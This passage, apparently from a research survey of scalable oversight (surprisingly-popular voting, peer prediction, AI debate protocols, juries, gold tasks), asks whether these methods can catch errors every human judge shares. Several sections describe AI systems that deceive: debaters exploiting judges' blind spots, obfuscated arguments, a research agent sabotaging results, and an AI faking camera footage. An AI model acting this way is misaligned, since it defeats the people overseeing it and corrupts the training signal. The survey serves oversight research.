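No voters: 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7

The average prediction is that 81% will vote yes, but only 67% do. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it is the correct answer. Under the truth serum, the first term of the payment is 0.62 for a no vote and −0.19 for a yes vote. Yes voters still have no reason to switch. They think Philadelphia is probably the capital, so they expect about 0.01 from voting yes and −0.55 from voting no.

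Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough. Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with a second one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and choose the rates so that both questions produce the same votes and confidence levels.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
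| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any method that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. People's predictions of the yes vote distinguish the questions because every prediction lies between the yes vote expected if the true answer is no and the higher one expected if it is yes. The predictions are therefore too high when the true answer is no and too low when it is yes. But if people would vote the same way whichever answer is true, the predictions match the votes and no answer is surprisingly popular.

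Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classed as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. Across 490 items, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. This total counts the same 50 capitals three times and the same 90 artworks twice, because different groups answered them. The reduction was 48% for capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

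The artwork results show how voting can magnify the effect of shared knowledge. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price once about 25% of the professionals voted for it.

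### A minority that knows better

The rule can overturn a majority only if some people know the right answer and expect others to get it wrong. To see why, suppose the right answer is "no", a share m of the panel votes for it, and everyone else votes yes. The yes voters predict an average yes vote of u, and the no voters predict v. The panel's average prediction of the no vote is then (1 − m)(1 − u) + m(1 − v). The rule picks "no" if this is less than the actual no vote, m, which simplifies to

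(1 − m)(1 − u) < mv

The left side cannot be negative, so the condition fails if m or v is zero. Suppose 10% of the panel know the answer and predict that 90% will vote yes. The rule then works as long as the majority predicts a yes vote above 90%. If the same 10% instead assume that most people also know the answer, and so predict a yes vote of only 10%, the majority would have to predict a yes vote above 98.9% for the rule to work.

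When every judge shares the error, m is zero and everyone votes "yes". No prediction can exceed 100%, so "yes" cannot be less popular than predicted. The surprisingly popular rule can therefore correct a majority's error, but not one that the whole panel shares.

A mistaken minority can also satisfy the condition. Suppose 10% of a panel believe that the Moon landings were faked and predict that 90% will disagree with them, while the other 90% predict that 99% will agree with them. The rule then selects the conspiracy theory. Prelec and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how people would vote in each possible world, so the number of conspiracy theorists would not surprise the majority. They also point out that the rule finds the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, which may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List's juries have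 the same limit.

### Paying people to match each other

Peer prediction pays people by comparing their reports with other people's. The simplest version pays two people whenever they give the same answer, but then everyone can earn the maximum by always saying "good". Many later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer.

Gao and colleagues illustrate what can still go wrong with students who grade each other's essays. Suppose half the essays are good, and a student who reads an essay carefully grades it correctly 80% of the time. Two careful students agree on 68% of essays and would agree on 50% by chance, so they earn the difference, 0.18 per essay. Two students who always say "good" earn nothing, because they would agree on every essay by chance too. But suppose half the essays are long, and two students call the long ones "good"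 and the rest "bad". They agree on every essay, against 50% by chance, so they earn 0.50 per essay without reading any.

Gao and colleagues prove that every scheme of this kind has the same weakness unless its designer knows in advance how the students' judgments are related. The payments depend only on the reports, which don't show what the students based them on, so students could earn the most by judging the essays' length instead of their quality. If careful reading also takes effort, then in some cases every student is better off when they all judge by length.

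A shared misconception has the same effect as essay length, even if no reviewer cheats. Reviewers who believe the mistaken schoolbook account of lift agree with each other and earn the full payment, while the engineer who reports the truth earns less. The schemes are designed to reward reviewers for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true.

Alternatively, a teacher can grade a random sample of the essays and pay students for matching those grades, with a flat fee for the rest. If a student values the effort of careful reading at £1, and careful reading raises the expected reward on a checked essay by £10, checking one essay in ten is enough, whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the cue and the payments, adding peer prediction does not reduce the number of essays the teacher must check for any of the schemes they examined.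 Peer payments give students an incentive to keep following the group, and the checks must outweigh that incentive.

The teacher's grades must be free of the shared error, or the students will earn money by repeating it. Laboratory tests are a safer basis for payment. A company that will test 200 of its 10,000 answers can ask reviewers to forecast the results for all 10,000 and pay them based on their forecasts for the 200. If it chooses the 200 at random after the reviewers submit their forecasts, their best strategy is to forecast every answer honestly. A reviewer who knows about a common misconception then has a reason to flag it even on answers that the company will never test.

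### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market for questions that nobody can settle. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the previous forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone before them receives

r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

where q is their forecast, q′ is the one before it, and r is the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen the most information, so r stands in for the truth. One difficulty is that people might exaggerate to influence r. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is nevertheless the best policy if enough later forecasters have information of their own. For example, if the initial odds are even and each forecaster has a clue that is right 70% of the time, their formula shows that 14 later forecasters are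 enough.

The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational and start from the same beliefs. Each possible clue must lead to a different forecast, and no clue may be arbitrarily weak or strong. The clues must also be conditionally independent. If everyone's clue comes from the same textbook, this assumption fails and the final forecast will reflect the textbook. An engineer who moves the forecast towards the truth will then lose money when later forecasters move it back. Standard proofs for ordinary prediction markets also assume conditional independence, but in those markets traders who supported a wrong final price still lose money when the outcome becomes known.

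*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes the proposal as a sequential form of peer prediction. It also casts doubt on settling a conventional market at its own closing price, because the tickets would then have no value apart from what traders expect each other to pay. In one market on whether scientific findings would replicate, traders correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, and the organisers paid them according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the replications to settle the market, so their accuracy is not evidence that settling a market at its own price works.

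### Predicting what a judge will come to believe

A market can also be settled by what a judge will believe after hearing more arguments. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training an AI this way. One model, the market maker, predicts what probability a human judge will eventually give to a claim. A second model, the adversary, tries to find the argument that will move the judge furthest from that prediction. If the market maker predicts 70% and the argument would bring the judge to 40%, the adversary earns a reward for the 30-point gap. The market maker then predicts again, taking the argument into account, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the market maker to answer questions.

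Market making could correct some errors that every judge shares at the start. The reviewers approve the schoolbook account of lift now, but the market maker should predict what they would think after learning that aeroplanes can fly upside down. The method depends on the judges recognising good arguments. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing all the counterarguments. To reduce this risk, the proposal lets the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings for signs of lying. These checks could expose a deliberate lie, but not a false claim that the model had learned as fact.

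Commenters on the proposal raised two further problems. First, the predictions may never settle, because there may always be another argument that changes the judge's mind. Suppose the true sum of 100 numbers is about 1,000. The adversary could show the judge a 20 and a 30, falsely claim to have picked them at random, and conclude that the sum is about 2,500. Hubinger replied that a later argument could correct the judge's mistake. Second, some questions may need much more thought than any in the training data. One commenter compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training stops after a fixed number of arguments, the market maker may learn to predict the opinion of a judge who is still confused. Hubinger preferred to continue until the predictions converge, but could not say how the trained model would handle such a question.

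*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) suggests market making between language-model agents as an alternative to debate. But if the agents have learned the same misconception, they can settle on it, just as human traders can.

### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models without an answer key. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer to the same question. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the loss, although the expert had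 only 135 million parameters.

The scores were less reliable when deception was common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. A misconception that most models share would probably be at least as hard to catch, since the models would repeat it without being told to deceive. The correlation between score and accuracy also varied by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

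Qiu and colleagues obtained similar results with Wen and colleagues' reading-task model, which was supposed to have learned deception from human approval. Its training was faulty, so it is a doubtful example of learned deception.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several models judge whether another model's answers were correct. They report accuracy gains of over 10% over existing methods on question sets including ARC, MMLU and GPQA. To pay two judges, they split the questions in half and count how often the judges give each combination of verdicts in each half. The counts for each half form a two-by-two table, and the payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. They prove that honesty maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the others do, but the proof assumes that each judge has only one piece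 of information about an answer, its own verdict.

A judge that knows the truth and also knows what the others believe can earn more by repeating their mistakes. Suppose two judges share the same misconceptions and each call 25 of the 50 answers in each half correct. The determinant for each half is then 25 × 25 = 625. If one judge learns the truth and, in each half, changes five verdicts from correct to incorrect and five from incorrect to correct, each determinant falls to 20 × 20 − 5 × 5 = 375. The product of the two determinants, and with it that judge's payment, falls by 64%.

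In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents wrote questions, answered them and graded each other. Their peer scores closely tracked accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common human misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result suggests that the agents did not all share those misconceptions, but TruthfulQA's answers have been public for years, so the agents may have learned them in training.

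The scheme in Robertson (2026), *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, needs neither ground truth nor peers. It pays a model according to how much its answers depend on the question. The scheme asks the model the same question twice and pays −1 if the answers differ. If they match, it asks randomly chosen questions until the original answer comes up again, and pays one less than the number of these questions. Robertson proves that the average payment equals a standard measure of the information that the answers carry about the questions. But a model can earn as much from consistent errors as from correct answers. A model asked for the capitals of the 50 US states earns 49 on average if it always names the same city for a given state and a different city for each state, whether or not those cities are the capitals.

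## Debate between AI systems: what can be proved

A payment scheme can give an engineer a reason to dispute the schoolbook account of lift, but it doesn't show the reviewers that the engineer is right. Debate is meant to do that by having two AI systems argue, each of which gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Whether debate can correct an error that every judge shares depends on how the judges respond to the arguments against it.

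### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose the system that made the most useful true statement. After training, the developer can use the systems' opening answers without running a debate.

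"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, recommend holidays. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a system that abandons its line loses, so neither lists every merit of both places. If each turn allowed ten possible statements, a six-turn debate could go a million different ways, and the judge would read only one. That debate is still informative if both systems choose their statements well, just as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence of who is better.

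The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

"AI safety via debate" proves a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program that can quickly and reliably check simple statements. Suppose one AI system, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, which is two too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. The opposing system, Bob, points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. If both systems have unlimited computing power, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of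 problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. A judge that only checks one system's answer can settle problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof.

The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. This saves human time, but one judgment can then decide the whole debate.

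### Errors that an argument can reach

A program can test whether a number is prime, but many of the questions developers care about depend on human judgment. Debate theorists therefore add a human oracle to the model. The oracle is a function that returns a person's answer to any question, but not the reasoning behind it.

Suppose Alice defends the schoolbook account of lift, and all the reviewers agree with her at first. Bob shows them a wind-tunnel film in which puffs of smoke above the wing reach the back edge before the puffs below it. If the reviewers accept that the film refutes Alice, Bob wins, and the debate has exposed an error that no poll of the same reviewers would have revealed. But they might decide that the film shows a special kind of wing, and dismiss everything else Bob can offer in a similar way. Alice then wins, and training teaches even a system that could give the correct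 account to give the schoolbook one instead.

Debate can therefore reveal only errors that judges abandon once they see the flaw. If judges still make an error after hearing every argument, the two-worlds problem returns, because they reach the same verdict whether the answer is right or wrong.

Judges who respond well to most arguments may still not be good enough. Suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob has 100 misleading replies, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the judges even after Alice's best response. The chance that at least one works is 63%, and training gives Bob an incentive to find it. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Some blind spots are unrelated to the subject being debated. In *AI Safety via Debate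 is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report that tricks such as jargon and padding moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Tolerating errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a form of debate that tolerates wrong human answers even when nobody knows which ones are wrong. The proposal, part of a series by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a stated distribution. That fraction includes errors everyone shares, because it covers every question people get wrong, whatever the reason.

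Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever a judge answers one of those questions during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

If Alice's statement is false, Bob can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong. The debate then runs as if the judges made no mistakes, so Alice loses, provided that the debate would work with perfect judges. If the statement is true, Bob will replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice wins only if her argument holds up no matter which answers he changes within his allowance.

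For example, suppose a distribution has 10,000 equally likely questions and ε = 1%, so people may be wrong on 100 of them and Bob may overwrite 100. Alice's argument relies on questions whose right answer is "yes", and it succeeds if the judges answer "yes" to a majority of them. If it relies on 401 questions, it always succeeds, because 100 human errors and 100 overwritten answers still leave 201 "yes" answers. If it relies on 99 questions, Bob can defeat it by reversing 50 of them, and if it relies on a single question, he only needs to reverse that one.

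These rules prevent errors from deciding a debate, but they don't identify the errors. Bob gains as much from overwriting an inconvenient right answer as from correcting a wrong one, so the fact that he overwrote an answer doesn't show that it was wrong.

A comment on the proposal gives a pessimistic analogy in which the debate is about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, and ε is a fraction of all possible programs. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. The same could happen with lift if questions about wings make up less than 1% of the distribution. Bob can then overwrite everything the judges say about wings, and the true account of lift will lose along with the false one. Misconceptions tend to concentrate in particular subjects, so an allowance large enough to cover a misconception may also cover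 the evidence against it.

Bob's choice must also cover every question that might come up, and there are far too many to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the question under debate. Whenever the debate consults a judge, the developer asks Cliff whether to overwrite the judge's answer, then resets Cliff so that one decision cannot depend on another. The developer also tests Cliff on questions sampled from the distribution, to check that it doesn't overwrite more than its allowed share of answers. Cliff would have to work out in advance much of how the debate might go, which Irving says could be very hard.

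The result also assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob could choose only sets of questions that have an efficient description, and a misconception might not match any such set. Irving expects some meaningful guarantee would still hold, but is not confident.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

How often people are wrong depends on which questions they are asked. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that reach the judges after trained debaters have steered the argument. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters have learned to end 40% of their debates on questions from that 1%. The judges are then wrong in at least 40% of debates, although they would still be 99% accurate in a survey of ordinary questions.

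Each way of measuring ε has a drawback. If the developer measures it on ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite the whole 1% and block false claims that rely on it, but he can also block every true claim that depends on those questions. If the developer measures ε on the questions that reach the judges, Bob needs an allowance of at least 40%, and few arguments can survive the loss of 40% of their evidence. The developer can observe the distribution of questions that reach the judges by running the trained debaters, whereas the distribution of ordinary questions may be unknown. But the distribution that reaches the judges changes whenever the debaters learn a new strategy, so an earlier estimate of ε may no longer apply.

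Wei Dai, a commenter on the proposal, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many questions have no ground truth to compare human answers with. Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, for instance larger teams with more expertise and more time. If the distribution is known, comparing those answers with ordinary ones gives some idea of ε. This finds only the errors that the better-resourced team doesn't share. If the team corrects 10 answers out of 1,000 and is right each time, ordinary judges are wrong on at least about 1% of questions, but the comparison sets no upper limit on their error rate. A sample of questions with independently known answers avoids this problem, but only for questions of the same kind.

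Irving's other suggestion is that the developer raise ε until debates stop making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the task allows, but people could still be wrong more often than the chosen ε.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which of Alice's numbers was wrong. Real systems have limited computing power, and Alice can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. The researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it appeared in practical work on debate.

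*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both systems know that at least one sub-claim is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If each level has ten sub-claims and only one is false, Bob has a one in a thousand chance of following the flaw down three levels by guessing.

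The judges would recognise a factor if Bob could show them one, so they are not at fault. But the effect on training resembles that of a shared error, because a false argument wins and the developer's records contain no sign of a problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that sub-claim, and human judgment is used only at the last level. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was and whether Alice got the direction right.

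Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and Alice earns little reward. If Alice hides the flaw among ten further sub-claims, Bob's error falls to about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot reliably tell from the truth, using not too much more computation than Alice. This holds only if Alice uses few sub-claims at each step, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number.

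The same rule can hurt a true argument. If the argument needs all ten of its true sub-claims, Bob can call each one slightly doubtful, and the conclusion looks very doubtful even though no single probability is far off. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Let δ be the largest chance that the answer to any one sub-claim is wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρδ, however the wrong answers are related.

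An argument with ten essential sub-claims has ρ = 10, and one that takes a majority vote among many pieces of evidence can have a ρ of about 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake.) Alice loses on average when her argument is unstable, even if it is true, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The protocol will probably not work well for mathematical proofs, because every step in them matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those separately.

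### How many debates it takes to catch a false claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Alice again breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and Alice loses if the objection is correct. If Bob doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there. At the last level, a human judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

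Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or just over one in four, of choosing a false sub-claim. If Alice had said only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion. Bob would then have to check all 50 to be sure, but the rules let him reject the argument instead.

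The general measure is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. For every group of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. In the example, Bob can give each of the 66 sub-claims a weight of 1/17, because at least 17 of them must be reversed to change the conclusion. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use 4 for a two-thirds majority in general. If all 99 papers had to be sound, each would need a weight of 1 and the sensitivity would be 99.

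Bob then picks sub-claims at random, in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false answers would change it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so Bob's chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/ρ. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which answers are false.

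A debate with d levels has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of following a false answer all the way down to the judge. For a sensitivity ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, that is 1/64. One debate will usually miss the lie, but about 190 independent runs catch it with 95% probability. To check the whole argument, judges would have to assess 99³ (nearly a million) papers or other items of evidence. An honest Alice never loses, however many times the debate runs, if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and keep the sensitivity below the limit. These guarantees hold for each individual question, while those of prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions.

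Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it treats the human oracle as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and the final questions are all different, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρᵈ human answers, or 58 for a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3. This limit applies even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. Improving on it would require some knowledge of how human judgment works, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgment the way they can read a program's code.

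### Correct according to the oracle

In these theorems, Li and colleagues define the correct answer to each final question as whatever the human oracle says, and the correct answers to all the larger claims follow from those. An honest debater is therefore one whose answers match what people would say at the end of the argument. If people would say that the schoolbook account of lift is true, the theorem guarantees that a debater who denies it will lose.

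Stability limits the damage from scattered human errors. If 66 of the 99 papers are sound and support the claim, the judges can wrongly reject up to 16 of them without changing the conclusion, because 50 remain. But suppose all the judges mistakenly believe that a valid statistical method is worthless, and 17 of the 66 papers use it. According to the oracle, only 49 papers then support the claim, so the claim counts as false under the theorem. If Alice defends it, Bob can win if the debate reaches one of the 17. Running the debate 190 times instead of once makes it more likely that Alice will lose for telling the truth.

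The same limit follows from the definition of stability. If every final judgment has at most a chance δ of being wrong, the conclusion of a three-level argument is wrong with a probability of at most ρ³δ, which is 6.4% when ρ = 4 and δ = 0.1%. Unlike the jury theorems, this bound does not require the judges' mistakes to be independent, but it does require δ to be small for every question the argument uses. δ is 100% on questions where every judge makes the same mistake, and the record of the debate does not show which questions those are.

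Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol leaves open the problem of systematic errors in human answers. Irving's overwriting rule is an attempt to address this problem by treating the oracle's answers as possibly wrong. But the rule needs an estimate of ε that the debate cannot supply.

### Checking a single system

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask when a judge could check one system's work without an opponent. They cite a proof that such checking cannot be efficient for every calculation that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

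Their first solution is for calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a system reports a result based on a list of human judgments, and changing up to 1% of them would not alter that result. If the reported result is wrong, more than 1% of the listed judgments must differ from what people would really say. Asking people about 299 randomly chosen items will then reveal a discrepancy with 95% probability, whether the list has 100,000 items or 100 million. The full method is more complicated because the system might also lie about which questions it needed to ask. Chen and colleagues therefore require the system to commit to a short summary of the list before the checks begin, and then to prove that the list matches both the summary and the calculation.

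As in debate, the checks compare the system's list with human opinion. Chen and colleagues suggest making a calculation more tolerant of human error by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Neither method would remove an error that all the people share.

The second solution applies when the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that its values at some points constrain its values everywhere else. The judge then needs to consult the oracle only once. A database can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can. Even if it could, the formula would only relate people's answers to each other, so it could not be used to check whether those answers are true.

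### Juries

Voudouris suggests having a jury decide each debate, as a partial remedy for judges' blind spots. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors that the jurors share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the concern in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper as showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

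The problem is worse in debate than in ordinary voting, because the debaters choose which arguments the jury hears. Suppose each juror has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict on 99% of possible arguments, and a 60% chance on the other 1%, which exploit a shared blind spot. Suppose also that the jurors' votes are independent within each kind of argument.

| Chance of a wrong verdict | One juror | Majority of 101 jurors |
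|---|---|---|
| Ordinary argument | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Blind-spot argument | 60% | 98% |
| Argument chosen at random | 10.5% | 1% |

When tested on randomly chosen arguments, the jury makes about a tenth as many mistakes as a single juror. But a dishonest debater who has learned to exploit the blind spot wins 60% of debates judged by one juror and 98% of those judged by the jury.

Recruiting some jurors who don't have the blind spot could fix this. If 40 of the 101 jurors came from a background without it and were wrong only 10% of the time on arguments that exploit it, the jury's error rate on those arguments would fall from 98% to about 1%. The developer wouldn't need to know which arguments those are. But this fix won't work for an error that every available judge shares, because there is no one without it to recruit.

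Tests on AI juries are consistent with this. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false beliefs before a debate. When most judges on a panel had the same false belief and used the same underlying model, majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from its five best AI judges. The best jury was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the leading models made most of the same mistakes.

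### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
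- An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
- The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Shared human errors could undermine the second claim. To defend it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge assesses every possible argument and counterargument. This procedure would take too much work to carry out, and debate is supposed to reproduce its result with a fraction of that work. But even the full procedure gives true results only if the judges make few systematic mistakes.

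The developer could measure systematic mistakes with trial debates in a field such as mathematics, where the right answers are known. The results might not carry over to fields without known answers, where the developer could check judges for known biases but could miss biases nobody has discovered yet. Buhl and colleagues add that it is hard to say how low the rate of systematic error would need to be.

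An additional proposed check applies to the agent's finished research papers. The developer runs several debates on each paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. This catches flaws that judges miss only occasionally, but not flaws that every judge overlooks.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This could work for known weaknesses, such as errors in reasoning about probability, because the developer could list them in advance. They do not think a developer could make a strong safety argument of this kind with current techniques, and they expect getting good human answers to be one of the hardest parts.

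## Checked answers and non-human signals: what they can establish

Polls, debates and most payment schemes rely on a human's final judgment, so they can miss an error that everyone shares. A company needs evidence from another source to expose such an error, and gold tasks (tasks with checked answers) and non-human signals can provide it.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a laboratory checks 300 answers drawn at random from all those the company needs to review, and the reviewers' verdicts match the laboratory's results every time. If reviewers were wrong on a fraction p of such answers, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9% when p is 1%, and lower for any higher error rate, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons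 a shortcut for complications they have never seen. After n operations without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. By the same rule, showing that the reviewers' error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checked answers without a reviewer error.

This bound covers all errors, including shared ones, and it doesn't require the reviewers' mistakes to be independent of each other. But it limits only the average error rate across all the questions the company might have drawn. Suppose 0.5% of those questions are about aviation, and the reviewers are wrong about all of them and right about everything else. There is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains no aviation questions, in which case the reviewers get a perfect score. The bound still holds, since their overall error rate is only 0.5%. But if users start asking mainly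 about aviation, or trained debaters steer arguments towards it, the same reviewers will be wrong most of the time. To rule this out, the company needs a separate sample of aviation questions.

Some questions have no gold answers. If the laboratory can test 70% of the company's answers, a perfect score on 300 of them limits the error rate among testable answers to 1%. The reviewers could still be wrong about everything in the other 30%, so the overall error rate could be as high as 30.7%. Testing a million more of the testable answers would only lower that limit to about 30%.

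The answer key must also come from a different kind of source than the judges. Suppose other reviewers write the key for the 300 tasks and get 12 answers wrong because of common misconceptions. A reviewer who shares those misconceptions can score 100%, while an engineer who makes no mistakes scores 96%. In general, a judge's true error rate can be as high as their rate of disagreement with the key plus the key's own error rate, so a perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy when the key's error rate is unknown.

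Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of known answers for testing how well people and AI agents judge research. One is tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert cannot, although these don't reveal errors that the experts share. The other is research projects completed after an AI agent's training data ended. These can reveal shared errors if an experiment or a proof settled the question, rather than just the opinion of other researchers.

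### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may have information that its overseers lack, and overseers could correct their own errors if they could get the system to report that information truthfully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has worked on this problem since 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap, even if no viewer could notice it.

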